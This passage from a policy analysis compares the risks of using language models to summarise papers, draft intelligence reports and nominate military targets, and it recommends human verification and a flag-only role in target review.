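| Question | Summarising unclassified papers | Drafting an intelligence report | Nominating a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an error usually cost? | Wasted time or a poor memo | A false belief, which may set forces moving | Lives, if reviewers miss it |
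| Can someone reverse it? | Yes, by correcting the memo | Yes, until someone acts on the report | Only before the strike |
| Can someone check the output independently in time? | Yes, against the paper | Often, if the checker understands the sources | For many fixed sites, but less often for moving targets |
| Is it better than present practice? | Probably faster, and accuracy is easy to measure | Unknown | Unknown |

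The proposals mostly agree on unclassified summaries. The task has a clear scope, the reader can open the original, and Article 36 and Directive 3000.09 have little relevance to it. Armed forces can reasonably use a tested model for this now, and the House's plan for fast deployment suits it well. The exceptions are documents such as maintenance manuals, where the mechanic should work from the original.

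Intelligence reports do not fit neatly into the categories. Boulanin lists intelligence analysis among the support functions, and a report is not a weapon under the directive. CSET's questions do cover such reports, and they help distinguish two tasks that look alike. Summarizing a few intercepts is a narrow task, and an analyst who reads the language can check the result. To determine what a ship's cargo is for, however, a model must draw an inference from scarce data, some of which an enemy may have planted.

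Generative AI is ready for limited use in condensing source material if every sentence points to its source and a qualified person opens those sources before the report goes out. The public evidence doesn't support letting a model draw conclusions from the material. An agency would also need a way to recall a false report, since a correction may not reach everyone who read the original.

The proposals differ most over target nomination. Supporters of a ban would stop it now. CSET would allow it with a tested system and qualified operators, and the Senate draft would require supervision and records. None of these conditions can replace results from the task itself, and no armed force has published results that would justify relying on a language model to propose targets.

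The argument for speed doesn't fill this gap, because it is strongest for mobile missile launchers, which militaries find mostly with radar and image recognition. Language models are more useful for reading long written files, which tend to concern fixed sites.

A language model could safely do more if it were allowed to flag problems with targets but not to propose them. It might search every available database for signs that a listed site has become a school or a clinic, and send doubtful files back to a person. A false alarm would usually cause a delay, which a commander can reverse. If the model missed a problem, the existing procedure would still apply, provided that staff did not treat the lack of a warning as clearance, as some reportedly did with Maven. The rules would therefore have to require the same human checks whether or not the model had flagged a problem.
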